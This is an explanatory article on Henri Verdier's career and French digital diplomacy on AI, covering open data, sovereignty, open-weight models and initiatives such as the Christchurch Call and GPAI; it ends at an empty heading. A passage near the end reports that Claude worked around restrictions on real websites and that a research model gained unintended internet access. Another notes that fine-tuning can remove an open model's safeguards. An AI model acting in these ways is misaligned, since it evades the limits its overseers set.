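# Henri Verdier and French digital diplomacy on artificial intelligence

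## Verdier's career and the office of digital ambassador

Henri Verdier, born in Toulouse in 1968, is a French entrepreneur and former senior official who served as France's Ambassador for Digital Affairs from 2018 to 2025. He negotiated for France on cybersecurity, terrorist content online, internet governance and, increasingly, artificial intelligence, and was its envoy for global governance at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In October 2025 he became director general of the Inria Foundation, a branch of Inria, the French national research institute for digital science. He came from outside diplomacy, and had first tried much of what he later argued for abroad while working in France on business registers, log-in systems and an instant-messaging service.

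Verdier, a graduate of the École normale supérieure with degrees in biology, philosophy and political sociology, began his career in digital publishing. The Internet Governance Forum's speaker profile, *Mr. Henri Verdier*, lists him as founding director of Odile Jacob Multimedia, an e-learning publisher, then as innovation adviser at the media group Lagardère and director of foresight at Institut Télécom, a group of engineering schools. He also co-founded MFG Labs, a data consultancy, and chaired Cap Digital, the Paris region's business cluster for digital content and services.

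In January 2013 Verdier entered government service as head of Etalab, the prime minister's office for open data, meaning data that administrations publish for anyone to reuse. His team rebuilt the national data portal, data.gouv.fr, so that the public could enrich official data and publish their own. The portal dates from 2011, although another profile, the Open Government Partnership's *Henri Verdier*, credits him with launching it. Prime Minister Manuel Valls made him the state's first chief data officer in September 2014, and a year later the government put him in charge of DINSIC (now DINUM), the directorate that coordinates the ministries' computing.

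### Platforms, data and the State as platform

The idea behind most of this work comes from *L'Âge de la multitude* (2012), a book Verdier wrote with Nicolas Colin, an official and entrepreneur. On 10 March 2026, after leaving office, Verdier summarised it in sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 2*, 2026). He said that Google, Facebook and their peers share a strategy of opening some of their assets to outsiders, then capturing part of the value created by what those outsiders build or contribute. His example was Google's search engine, which draws on hyperlinks that millions of people wrote for their own reasons.

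A company that wants others to build on its systems has to break them into small modules that many applications can reuse. It also has to let data flow between them through application programming interfaces (APIs), the agreed formats in which one program requests data from another. Colin and Verdier ended the book with a conjecture that a government could work the same way. In this model, called the State as platform, the state supplies shared data, software interfaces and identity services, and others build on them. The analogy with Google is imperfect in one respect, since a company opens its assets to take a share of the revenue and a state has no comparable share to take. The state benefits instead from cheaper administration and from services it did not have to design itself.

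As chief data officer, Verdier applied the idea to data. His report to the prime minister for 2016 and 2017 was titled *La donnée comme infrastructure essentielle*, "data as essential infrastructure". Many services depend on a register of companies or addresses much as traffic depends on a road, so somebody has to keep it up to date and guarantee access. According to the 2026 testimony, Verdier found that some administrations were working from a seventh-generation copy of Sirene, the national register of businesses, or of the social security register, with data up to six months out of date, because accessing the original in real time was too complicated. The Digital Republic law of 2016 gave nine reference datasets, including Sirene, formal status as a public data service.

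The other half of the programme concerned people. *Des startups d'État à l'État plateforme* (2017), which Verdier wrote with the software entrepreneur Pierre Pezziardi, explains how "startups d'État" could lead to a State as platform. A startup d'État is a small team inside an administration, usually formed around an official who has run into a concrete problem. It releases a rough first version of a service within months, improves it with its users and closes if the service attracts no users. DINSIC's incubator, beta.gouv.fr, created more than fifty of these teams in its first three years. The two halves of the programme depend on each other, because a team of three or four can build a usable service quickly only if identity checks and official data are already available.

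FranceConnect, which lets people sign in to public services with one verified account, is the best-known of those shared components. Verdier told the Assemblée nationale that 40 million people use it daily. That cannot be right, because FW.MEDIA's *De la DINUM à ARIANE* (2026) gives 45 million users and 480 million connections over a year, or about 1.3 million connections a day.

Verdier thinks India went further. He told the deputies that the Indian state requires every bank to implement free payment APIs, and that more than six hundred private services compete on top of them. Google holds most of the market but owns neither the data nor the infrastructure, so it cannot shut the others out. In Bangalore, rickshaw drivers had been asking why they should give Uber 40% of their income. Their union was able to buy its own booking app for about 5,000 euros because an open standard already described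 journeys, identities and transactions. Verdier said the Indian architects of these systems want the state to step in when a monopoly might capture the market, when so many people benefit that public money is the simplest way to pay, or when an intermediary stands between two groups of customers and could cheat both, and that they leave everything else to companies. He admires these systems and cited no Indian critics of them.

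### Building, buying and the price of Tchap

Verdier argues for in-house developers because an organisation that can no longer produce software loses the ability to buy it well. He told the inquiry that one ministry's computing department had nearly a thousand staff, of whom two were developers and the rest buyers. He had seen projects in which the state bought the specifications, the tender documents, help in choosing the supplier, the service itself and the acceptance tests. Nobody on the state's side knew enough at any stage to tell whether a price was reasonable, and he said he could cite dozens of bills that were twenty times too high.

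His example is Tchap, an instant-messaging service for civil servants that he helped to launch. It now costs 11 cents per official per year and has 400,000 weekly users, out of about two million officials. When he ran the directorate, the best commercial offer was 20 euros per official. If these figures are taken at face value, Tchap is about 180 times cheaper.

Verdier then conceded that the example was not completely honest, because it compares an offer about ten years old with a service that has since stabilised. He said the gap at the time was about a factor of ten, which implies a cost of roughly 2 euros a head. The 11 cents may well leave out part of the cost of building the service, since for two million officials it comes to 220,000 euros a year, enough for two or three engineers. The factor of ten is the better figure to use, and it is enough to support his argument that a buyer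 with its own developers can recognise such an offer as expensive and has an alternative.

Verdier does not want the state to replace private suppliers, and said that nobody had ever intended it to become a cloud operator. With Tchap, the alternative was to help a free-software publisher improve its product. Such software is part of the digital commons, which are digital resources that a community maintains and anyone may use, such as Wikipedia or the map OpenStreetMap. Verdier, who has founded three French companies, disagreed with the objection that the state should favour French firms. He said that customers who pay far above the market price do not help a company, because it may never find any others.

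His own directorate, DINUM, had little power to impose any of this. By his account, the ministries' computing departments spend about 4 billion euros a year, half of it on licences from companies such as Microsoft, SAP and Oracle, while DINUM has a budget of 50 million. It has no authority over those departments' budgets or hiring, though it can suspend a badly designed project worth more than 8 million. The government has since decided to strengthen it. FW.MEDIA reported in June 2026 that DINUM was to become ARIANE, an authority for AI and the state's digital systems.

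### What an administration must disclose about an algorithm

The Digital Republic law also gave people a right to know how an algorithm contributed to a decision about them. Under the law and its implementing decree of March 2017, for example, a family can find out how software contributed to an office's calculation of their benefit. Axelle Lemaire, then the minister for digital affairs, took the bill through Parliament, and the law was more her work and Parliament's than Verdier's.

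1. The decision must carry an explicit notice that the office used algorithmic processing. The notice gives the purpose of the processing and tells the family that it may ask for an explanation, and how.
2. If the family asks, the office must explain, in intelligible form, how far and in what way the processing contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters it applied to this family's case and with what weights, and what operations it performed.
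3. If the office refuses, the family can turn to CADA, the independent commission on access to administrative documents, and after that to the courts.

Administrations with at least fifty staff must publish online the rules of the main algorithms behind their individual decisions, even if no one requests them.

The second step is more demanding, because the family is entitled to the weights applied to its own case, in words it can follow. Publishing source code would not be enough. The duty does not cover secrets protected by law, and people receive most of the explanation only if they see the notice and write in to request it. In 2018 Parliament also exempted universities from disclosing how they rank applicants on the national admissions platform, Parcoursup, provided that candidates could obtain the criteria and the reasons for the decision. Other rules were tightened that year. A decision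 that software takes alone is void without the notice (since July 2020), and the Constitutional Council held that an algorithm that revises its own rules without human control cannot be the sole basis of a decision, because the administration has to be able to explain it.

Etalab's role was practical, and it had no power to punish an office that stayed silent. In April 2016, before the law passed, it joined the tax authority in opening the source code of the income-tax calculator and invited programmers to work with the code. In 2019, after Verdier had left for the foreign ministry, Etalab published a guide to administrations' obligations.

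His first sustained international work came through the Open Government Partnership, a body of governments and civil-society groups that promotes transparency. Each member government writes an action plan with civil society, and independent reviewers assess the results. Verdier worked on France's entry in 2014 while at Etalab and, as head of DINSIC, supported France's one-year chairmanship from autumn 2016, which included a summit in Paris that December. The partnership is a small example of multi-stakeholder governance, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part in making rules alongside governments. An ambassador for digital affairs has to work both in this kind of governance and in multilateral governance, in which states make rules among themselves, as at the United Nations.

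### The ambassador's office

France had sent specialists to internet negotiations since 2005, under various titles. Verdier's predecessor, David Martinon, a career official with no technical background, took over the negotiations in 2013 and became the first "ambassador for digital affairs" in November 2017. A month later the foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, published an international digital strategy. Martinon's best-known achievement, the Paris Call on security in cyberspace, dates from 12 November 2018. The government had appointed Verdier by decree in October, but according to the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères' *Rapport d'activité 2019* he took up the post only on 15 December.

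Following Le Drian's strategy, the ministry gave its digital diplomacy five aims, which also defined the ambassador's field:

- to promote and regulate innovation and the mastery of breakthrough technologies, notably AI;
- to guarantee the security and stability of the digital space;
- to promote human rights, democratic values and the French language online;
- to strengthen the influence and appeal of French digital companies and institutions;
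- to contribute to the governance of the internet, keeping it open and diverse while supporting trust in its use.

Digital sovereignty is a common theme in these, though the phrase causes confusion. Verdier uses it to mean the ability of a state or people to make its own decisions about technology and have them carried out. In 2020 he gave deputies the examples of setting privacy rules, having an industrial policy, choosing a cybersecurity doctrine and barring certain suppliers. He did not mean state control of the internet or self-sufficiency, and he held that France could be sovereign in this sense together with Germany or Spain.

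The office's work on AI involves several specialized terms. A general-purpose AI model can be used for many tasks; in the European debates of 2023, people mostly called it a foundation model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, even if the maker keeps the data and training code private. Open-source AI meets a stricter standard, under which anyone may use, study, change and share the model and has enough information to do so. Public-interest AI means data, models and tools funded and run for public benefit rather than mainly for profit. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. GPAI stands for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental and expert body that France and Canada initiated.

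The ambassador coordinates the drafting of French positions on international digital questions and defends them before other governments and companies. According to the ministry's report, he must consult, among others, the ministries of justice, the armed forces, the economy, culture and the interior, the cybersecurity agency and the secretariat for European affairs. On the taxation of digital companies, the economy ministry represents France at the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation. He does not lead an embassy. The Sénat's *Le contrôle budgétaire relatif aux ambassadeurs thématiques*, an audit of the twenty "thematic" ambassadors in post in January 2020, notes that they have no accreditation to any state or international organisation. No general text set out their duties, so these depended on individual mission letters, which nearly a third of the ambassadors lacked. Verdier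 had one, which required him to report on his work.

Verdier had few resources. The Sénat found that in 2019 his staff consisted of one junior civil servant and two people on temporary contracts, plus a secretariat he shared with the other thematic ambassadors. It put the average cost of a thematic ambassador at 186,000 euros a year, including staff. The ministry reports that Verdier made 35 trips abroad in 2019 and held cybersecurity dialogues with Britain, India, Israel, Japan and Russia. He also brought some of beta.gouv.fr's habits to the job. A team he set up to counter disinformation wrote open tools that anyone could use, including a detector of suspicious Twitter accounts and an interface through which volunteers classified political advertisements on Facebook.

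### The case for a firmer footing

As Verdier's term ended, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique argued that the post depended too much on its holder. The think tank's paper *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025) counts seven full-time equivalents in his office in June 2025, including an apprentice and an intern. His Danish counterpart had twelve people in Copenhagen, a branch in Silicon Valley and technical advisers in several embassies. Inside the French foreign ministry, other directorates often paid the ambassador little attention, and some bypassed him on cybersecurity and information manipulation. The president's office had taken over the large digital conferences. The think tank observes that even for the AI summit, the ambassador's main task was to run a working group on global governance.

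Some of Renaissance Numérique's evidence suggests that a small office with no formal powers could still get things done. The think tank found that the ministry's departments had learned to consult Verdier early, because whatever he said in public committed France, and that this informal coordination strengthened his authority. France had also started a network of European digital ambassadors, with a core of six or seven countries that coordinated every week. The think tank's main worry is that influence based on habit and personal standing is lost when the person leaves.

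It therefore recommended a stable remit, a seat at all relevant meetings between ministries, a direct channel to the president's office, a post dedicated to following European digital legislation, and a fund for digital diplomacy. It acknowledged that budget cuts might rule out a larger team and suggested relying on organisations such as Afnic, which manages the .fr domain, for information from the forums they attend. It also recommended keeping the old title because adding "AI" might narrow the job.

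By decree of 10 December 2025, the government named Clara Chappaz, who had been minister for AI and digital affairs until October, as ambassador for digital affairs and artificial intelligence, according to ActuIA's *Clara Chappaz*. On 24 August 2026, the cabinet appointed Adrien Abecassis, director of policy initiatives at the Paris Peace Forum, to succeed her, as Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026) reports. Chappaz moved to President Macron's staff as adviser on digital affairs, AI and France's appeal to investors, according to FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026).

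## His case against concentrated control of AI

Most of what Verdier says about AI concerns who controls it. As businesses, newsrooms, schools and ministries build their work around a few companies' services, they find it harder to leave. A government that depends on these companies can still pass the laws its voters want, but a company that dislikes a law can ignore it, withdraw its service or ask its home government to retaliate. Such dependence is much easier to prevent than to undo, so Verdier wants competition, regulation and shared resources in place while the market is still taking shape. He held part of this view well before ChatGPT, calling the need for AI regulation "obvious and urgent" in *The politics of regulation in the age of AI* (Verdier, 2020).

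### The precedent of social networks

Verdier's argument comes largely from his work on social media. *Le business de la haine* ("the business of hate"; Missika and Verdier, 2022), written with Jean-Louis Missika, a media sociologist and former deputy mayor of Paris, traces media regulation from the nineteenth century to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The two men worry less about hateful posts than about the platforms' business model, which is to sell advertising targeted by what each user does online. The algorithms that serve this business separate people into groups that rarely meet an opposing view. Citizens can then no longer agree on the facts underlying their disagreements, and a democracy cannot settle those disagreements without agreed facts. Missika and Verdier want to treat the space for public debate as a commons that neither a company nor a state can appropriate.

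About two weeks before the book came out, Verdier explained to CEPA, an American think tank, why he would regulate social networks but not the internet itself. He said the internet is neutral and decentralised, and anyone can add a service to it, whereas Facebook, YouTube and Twitter are companies that choose which content to promote and don't let outsiders plug in services or study their algorithms. He also cited an American precedent, the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to air contrasting views. He said the Supreme Court adopted it in 1943, but the Federal Communications Commission introduced it in 1949 and the Court upheld it in 1969.

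Governments could have acted earlier. Verdier recalled in *Are we moving towards global regulation of AI?* (2024) that there was a tacit agreement not to regulate social networks, and that ten years later the companies were worth a trillion dollars and very hard to redirect. His best evidence about bargaining power is the case of Google News. When Spain tried to make Google pay newspapers for their content, Google shut the service there, and it hinted that it would do the same when Germany considered a similar law. After the European Union adopted its copyright directive, Google began to pay. The example supports his view that Europe should regulate as a bloc, but it is weaker support for acting early, because Google was already dominant when the directive passed.

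After leaving office, Verdier applied the lesson to AI in the Open Government Partnership's *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* (2026). He expects the next two years to be decisive because governments are now writing their AI strategies and purchasing rules. Once an administration has bought a system and tied itself to a supplier, correcting the choice becomes "exponentially more difficult". Yet he ended his March 2026 testimony to the Assemblée nationale more hopefully, saying that dominant positions in digital technology are rarely permanent and that new giants can displace today's within five years. Both statements can be true if users move from one dominant supplier to the next, but then there will be other openings, so the two-year deadline looks too strict.

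Generative AI adds a different problem. In 2024 Verdier listed deepfakes and the manipulation of opinion among its malicious uses. *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), his published conversation with the philosopher Anne Alombert and the entrepreneur Philippe Lemoine, discusses a world in which recordings can't prove anything in court because someone will always reply that they are fake. Verdier expected this within two or three years. That is probably too pessimistic, as courts can also ask who made a recording and who has handled it since. Alombert worries more broadly that people who expect fakery may stop believing authentic material too, and that a society without trust cannot hold a discussion at all.

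The danger is similar to the one in the 2022 book, but it has little to do with monopoly. A forger needs only one capable model, which can be a freely available one, so breaking up the largest AI companies would not make recordings easier to trust.

### Sovereignty and its four levers

Verdier ties sovereignty to democracy. He told CEPA that the people are sovereign only if the state is strong and autonomous enough to carry out what they decide. In 2026, for example, he argued that democracy becomes an empty shell if voters cannot choose to protect their personal data or keep pornography away from their children. Several European partners long suspected France of wanting to control the internet as China does, and French diplomats learned to say "strategic autonomy" instead of "sovereignty".

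He does not believe that any country can be fully independent. He told the deputies that when President Trump announced extra tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing threatened to raise the price of rare earths, and the dispute was over in three weeks. In his view, Europe needs enough bargaining power to stop others from imposing solutions on it.

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access overnight to Uber, Amazon and Netflix when the United States placed him under sanctions. He also lost access to some French services, because a company subject to American law, such as PayPal, handled part of the transaction. A member of the Assemblée nationale has raised the same worry about AI with the economy minister, asking which sovereign solutions France could count on when a foreign power "again" cuts off access.

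A useful product can also create dependence. France's domestic intelligence service has a contract with the American data-analysis company Palantir, which Verdier told the inquiry he had always considered a mistake, though he had no part in the decision. When he raised concerns, he was assured that sensitive data was stored on machines with no network connection. He was willing to believe this, but an agency that can suddenly store a hundred times more data soon cannot work without the software, and cannot credibly refuse if the supplier changes its prices. Verdier thinks many French firms similarly risk becoming subcontractors to whoever supplies their AI. He compared their future to that of Deliveroo's couriers, who take instructions from an algorithm and whose hourly pay, he said, had fallen by 35% in two years.

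Verdier wants France to use four levers for strategic autonomy: support for start-ups, national integration, stronger regulation and open standards. For him, a market in which a hundred suppliers compete fairly is already a healthy form of sovereignty. National integration, which keeps a whole supply chain at home, can suit a field such as defence. But he warned that "changing the nationality of the tyrant" is not enough, because a French monopoly would be no better for democracy than an American one. He hopes for European capacity to process data, but not for a European Palantir.

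Verdier prefers short regulations. While still ambassador, he told the Irish news site The Journal that rules should be "smart and small" (*World needs global regulation to manage Artificial Intelligence spread, French expert says*). By his count, the Suez Canal agreement ran to seven pages and the Channel Tunnel treaty to 7,000. In 2024 he thought that the EU's data-protection law, the existing responsibilities of publishers and two or three other texts might be enough to regulate AI. He admires the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because it lets companies choose how they deal with terrorist content or harassment but makes them account for the means they use. He told the inquiry that he did not know whether Europe's rules would withstand American pressure, and that J.D. Vance had threatened to take the United States out of NATO if the EU fined an American social network.

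Verdier's main example of open standards is India's payment system, though he is wrong to say that Google holds most of that market. Figures from the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the system, have for years put PhonePe, majority-owned by Walmart, ahead of Google Pay, with the two together handling around four-fifths of payments. The public standard has kept the market open to newcomers, but the market is still concentrated. The standard is still a gain by Verdier's own test, because India could replace either company without rebuilding its payment system.

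He tried something similar on a small scale in 2015. The French state was about to publish a large cloud-computing tender that had taken three years to prepare, and Verdier had learned that no French company would bid. He proposed a clause requiring a migration test before anyone signed, to check that the state could leave the chosen supplier within fifteen days. His superiors refused. A ministry could easily apply the same idea to AI by requiring proof that its application still works when another company's model replaces the first.

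### Public money for open models

Asked in a May 2024 interview to name the greatest risk of AI, Verdier chose monopoly. He said that good open-source models already existed and that "the real battle" was over whether governments would spend enough public money training such models for everyone. If they did, he said, people could innovate without asking anyone's permission.

He used "open source" loosely. Many of the models that people called open source in 2024, such as Meta's Llama, were open-weight models whose makers kept the training data private. According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), the G7's digital ministers, meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026, approved a shared set of terms for AI openness, drawn up with the body that maintains the open-source definition.

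Verdier's case for public money is that digital commons can otherwise become dependent on a private company. He told the deputies that free software and open standards stop any single company from seizing control of the whole system, though they do not give Europe that control. They also need people to maintain them. The Firefox browser's code stayed free, but Verdier said that Google had gradually "cannibalised" Mozilla, the organisation that makes it, by supplying so many developers and so much money that Mozilla became completely dependent. As ambassador he supported a European consortium for digital commons, whose budget he put at a few million euros.

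Funding a model and publishing its weights may still not produce a commons. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means for the Future* argues that open weights, open datasets and even the formal definition of open-source AI concern whether others can copy, run and modify the product, but leave open who maintains it and who decides what comes next. The article recommends that countries pool their investment in maintainers and in a common industrial policy. This fits the Mozilla example and strengthens Verdier's demand for funding, but it also means that a one-off grant to train a model would achieve little.

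Verdier does not want Europe to copy the largest American models. He told the inquiry that the race to build gigantic models is a form of ideological domination, and that China, India and many European researchers see a different future for AI. In the conversation with Alombert and colleagues, he said that Silicon Valley has a near-monopoly in behavioural advertising, but that advertising as a whole accounts for only 1% of world GDP. In his view, factories, farmers, lawyers and teachers need data that the giants do not have, and do not need a model that knows everything about everyone. He expects small, locally relevant models to serve them with far less energy. He suggested that Europe might use digital technology to cut its factories' consumption of energy and raw materials by 30%.

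Verdier also objects to concentrated control because of its effect on languages. He told The Journal that India and Brazil together have more than 2,000 native languages, and that a language without a good AI model will drop out of working life and then disappear. A company selling to the world has little commercial reason to build models for most of these languages.

Martin Tisné, who was the Paris summit's envoy for public-interest AI, makes a related argument in the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026). He thinks only China and the United States can hope to control every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and that other countries should share an open set of components. He argues that for most public uses, models are becoming interchangeable, the value lies in the applications, and the crucial investments are in data and open source. This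 is persuasive for a benefits office or a hospital's records, but less so for advanced research or cybersecurity, where the strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead and come from a few American companies. If France invested only in small models, it would continue to rent the strongest ones from those companies.

### The dispute over open weights

A company that offers its model only through its own servers can filter requests, suspend abusive customers and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Once the company publishes the weights, it loses these controls, because copies spread to machines it cannot reach. Someone who has the weights can also remove the model's built-in safeguards. A model refuses to help with a cyberattack, for example, because its developer trained it to refuse, and further training on examples in which it complies can undo this at a tiny fraction of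 the cost of the original training.

Researchers can examine an open-weight model directly instead of relying on its maker's account. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a supplier. No foreign government can switch off a copy already on a French server, which addresses the Guillou problem better than any contract could. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026), which promotes open technology for development, says that open models cost less than paid access to closed ones when governments use them at scale, but that they need rigorous trust and safety tools.

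For the small models Verdier favours, the benefits of openness clearly outweigh the risks, because a model that schedules factory maintenance is of little use to an attacker. Openness is harder to defend for the most capable models, and open models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The best American open model was about six months behind.

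European users of open models may thus replace an American supplier with a Chinese one. Lemoine told Verdier that many American companies already use small models derived from Chinese open ones by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Verdier was amused by the White House's complaint that Chinese industry depends on stolen American technology. He replied that this was a thief robbing a thief, because American models came from copying the whole web without respecting any licence.

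Depending on a Chinese open model is less serious than depending on an American provider, because Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, cannot disable a copy that someone has downloaded, whereas an American provider can close an account overnight. But users still depend on Moonshot for the next version, and they cannot easily tell what its engineers put into or left out of the training data. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, Europe would be left with ageing models unless it had paid for its own. This risk is perhaps the strongest argument for the public funding Verdier wants, stronger than the one he made in 2024, when the leading open models came from American and French companies.

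### Monopoly and loss of control

In the May 2024 interview Verdier also said he did not see an autonomous AI destroying humanity as a real possibility, "at least not with the models that are being developed right now". He told The Journal that treating AI merely as an existential risk is an oversimplification. In his 2026 essay for the Open Government Partnership he complained that talk of "AI safety" has often focused on unknown future dangers while present harms go unaddressed.

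His examples of those present harms do not fit his argument about monopoly well. He cites the algorithm that set British school-leavers' A-level grades in 2020, a Dutch fraud-detection system, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients. Public authorities ran all three. They are good evidence for independent oversight and a right to appeal, but a more competitive AI market would not have prevented them.

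By June 2026 he had not announced a change of mind on existential risk, but he gave a new reason for his position. He told Alombert and Lemoine that AI researchers worry that their models have no idea that reality exists, since a model can answer a question on quantum mechanics without grasping that there is a space in which someone has lost their keys. He said that scenarios in which an AI starts a nuclear war always begin from this lack of understanding. In the same conversation he described "constitutional AI", a training method used by the American company Anthropic, as an effort to align models with the Constitution of the United States, but the constitution is a set of principles that Anthropic wrote itself. This small error suggests that he follows the politics of AI more closely than the research on controlling it.

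Events that autumn made his explanation harder to defend, because they showed that AI systems could act on the real world in ways their makers had not intended, whatever the systems understood about it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

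None of this proves that AI will permanently escape human control, and Anthropic judged the impact of its own incidents minimal. Verdier's 2024 statement was about the models of that year and holds up for them, but it cannot be assumed to apply to later ones. When the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low, mainly because their capabilities were still limited. Because that judgement depends on limited capabilities, it has to be made again for each generation of models.

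Concentrating AI in a few companies can worsen the risk of losing control of it. A few companies train the most powerful systems and often use them internally before anyone outside has seen them. METR based part of its assessment on examples that the public version of Anthropic's report left out. People who fear either runaway AI or unaccountable companies would want outside inspectors at these companies.

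They would disagree about open weights. OpenAI says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which is possible only because the model runs on machines the company controls. Nobody could do the same for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A government that shares both fears could fund open models for ordinary public uses and rely on audits and competition law for the most capable ones. This would fit most of what Verdier has proposed, but it requires a capability threshold above which even publicly funded models stay closed, and he did not suggest one in these interviews.

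## How France's international digital initiatives work

In May 2024, Verdier said he wanted countries to make collective decisions about dangerous uses of AI. Any country can ban such a use on its own territory, he argued, but it will hesitate if it expects its rivals to carry on. He said that nobody wanted "unilateral disarmament". He wanted Europe to legislate as a bloc but did not want an international order in which each power applies its own laws beyond its borders.

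From 2018 France approached such problems in much the same way each time. The president launched a short voluntary text, often with another head of government and at a large conference in Paris. States signed it and, in most cases, so did companies and civil-society groups. A small secretariat or a body of experts then followed it up. A voluntary text can be ready in weeks, while a treaty takes years. It can also be signed by companies such as Facebook or Microsoft, whose cooperation it needs and who cannot sign treaties. However, no court or inspector can enforce it.

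### Three voluntary texts

President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and activists discuss internet policy but make no binding decisions. Its supporters endorse nine principles, such as protecting elections from foreign interference online and stopping companies from hacking back at their attackers. Any state, company or organisation may join, and nobody checks whether supporters follow the principles. Verdier took up his post a month after the launch and worked on the follow-up. According to the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères, in 2019 he ran a platform for supporters to exchange ideas and organised the first anniversary at the Paris Peace Forum. By then 78 states, 634 companies and business associations and 343 civil-society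 organisations supported the call. The United States joined in 2021. Russia and China, which Western governments often accuse of cyberattacks, have not joined.

Verdier led the French negotiations with other governments and with technology companies on the Christchurch Call. The call followed an attack on 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Copies of the video spread faster than the platforms could remove them. In April, Verdier went to San Francisco with German, British and European Commission counterparts to meet Facebook, Twitter, Google, Microsoft and smaller services. Macron and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, launched the call in Paris on 15 May. The companies promised to keep terrorist and violent extremist content off their services and to examine whether their algorithms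 lead users towards it. Governments promised to enforce their own laws against it while respecting human rights. France and New Zealand ran the secretariat, and 48 states had joined by the time of the ministry's report for 2019.

The follow-up to the Christchurch Call changed how companies handle an attack. Verdier took part in the talks that reformed the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had set up to share digital fingerprints of terrorist images. The forum became more independent of those companies, and governments and companies agreed a joint protocol for crises. When a gunman in Buffalo, New York, broadcast his attack on Twitch in May 2022, the company cut the stream within two minutes. But a viewer had already saved a copy, and one version drew more than three million views on another site. Work on algorithms has moved more slowly.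 Nearly six years after the Call's launch, the software non-profit OpenMined was still presenting the method for algorithmic transparency it had developed with the Call as an innovative project, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*.

The International Partnership for Information and Democracy began with the campaign group Reporters Without Borders, but only states can sign it. Signatories endorse principles for the online space, such as that platforms should be open about how they rank content and should promote reliable information. Thirty states signed at the United Nations in September 2019, and more than fifty have now signed. The Forum on Information and Democracy, a separate body run by civil-society organisations, turns the principles into policy recommendations that governments are not obliged to adopt. In its report, the ministry credits Verdier with supporting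 the work of Reporters Without Borders but does not present him as the partnership's negotiator. The partnership has less influence over companies than the Christchurch Call because companies have made no commitments under the partnership.

### The Global Partnership on AI

France's first big initiative on AI became less ambitious over time. In December 2018, Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess published research and whose member governments approve the summary line by line. According to *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020), about a year later the project had a new name, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and the support of every G7 country except the United States. The Trump administration feared that the new body would slow American companies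 down and preferred to leave the subject to the OECD. The United States joined in May 2020, partly because it wanted democracies to offer an alternative to China's use of AI.

The ministry's report dates the launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) to October 2019, at a forum in Paris, but the fifteen founding members formally started it in June 2020. The report describes Verdier as "associated" with the project and says that he followed the negotiations during France's G7 presidency. He had a smaller role in GPAI than in the Christchurch Call, and the idea for GPAI was announced before he took office.

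The members of GPAI are states and the European Union. They subscribe to the OECD's AI principles, which are non-binding guidelines from 2019. Ministers met in a council, while experts from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society worked in four groups. CEIMIA, a centre in Montreal, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and a centre at Inria in Paris supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. The OECD hosted the secretariat. By March 2024 the partnership had 29 members, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025).

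GPAI ran its own projects rather than assessing the world's research as the IPCC does. One was about "data trusts", institutions through which a community can decide together who uses its data. CEIMIA's researchers began by mapping local sources of data in the Lake Chad basin, where climate change is forcing people to move. They then built a tool that helps an organisation judge how well it governs its data, as CEIMIA's *2023 GPAI Summit Project Retrospective* explains. Another project provides expert mentors to teams building AI systems, and it opened applications for a third international group in 2025.

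GPAI has mostly evaluated itself. Its experts reviewed the delivery and impact of all four groups in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022. Ministers assessed it more briefly in New Delhi in February 2026, praising it for building "important bridges between research and AI policy development" (GPAI, 2026), but they gave no example of a law or a company's practice that had changed as a result. GPAI has produced practical tools and a network of more than 240 experts, but there is little sign that it has influenced the companies that build the most capable models.

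In July 2024 the OECD and GPAI merged their AI work under GPAI's name, which brought 44 countries together on an equal footing. The OECD secretariat now tracks national policies, collects data on computing capacity and runs the system through which AI companies report their own safety practices under the G7's voluntary code of conduct. The expert centres, which now include one in Tokyo, remain separate from the secretariat's work and depend on national funding. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists nine projects for 2026, including one to build datasets and models for different languages and cultures, a goal close to Verdier's own.

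The merged body is still growing. At a ministerial meeting during the Paris summit of February 2025, seven more states said they were interested in joining, according to the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025). One of the seven, Malta, joined a year later, along with Saudi Arabia, which was not on that list. Each new member adds to GPAI's reach, but Saudi Arabia's entry makes the body harder to present as a partnership of democracies.

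### The United Nations track

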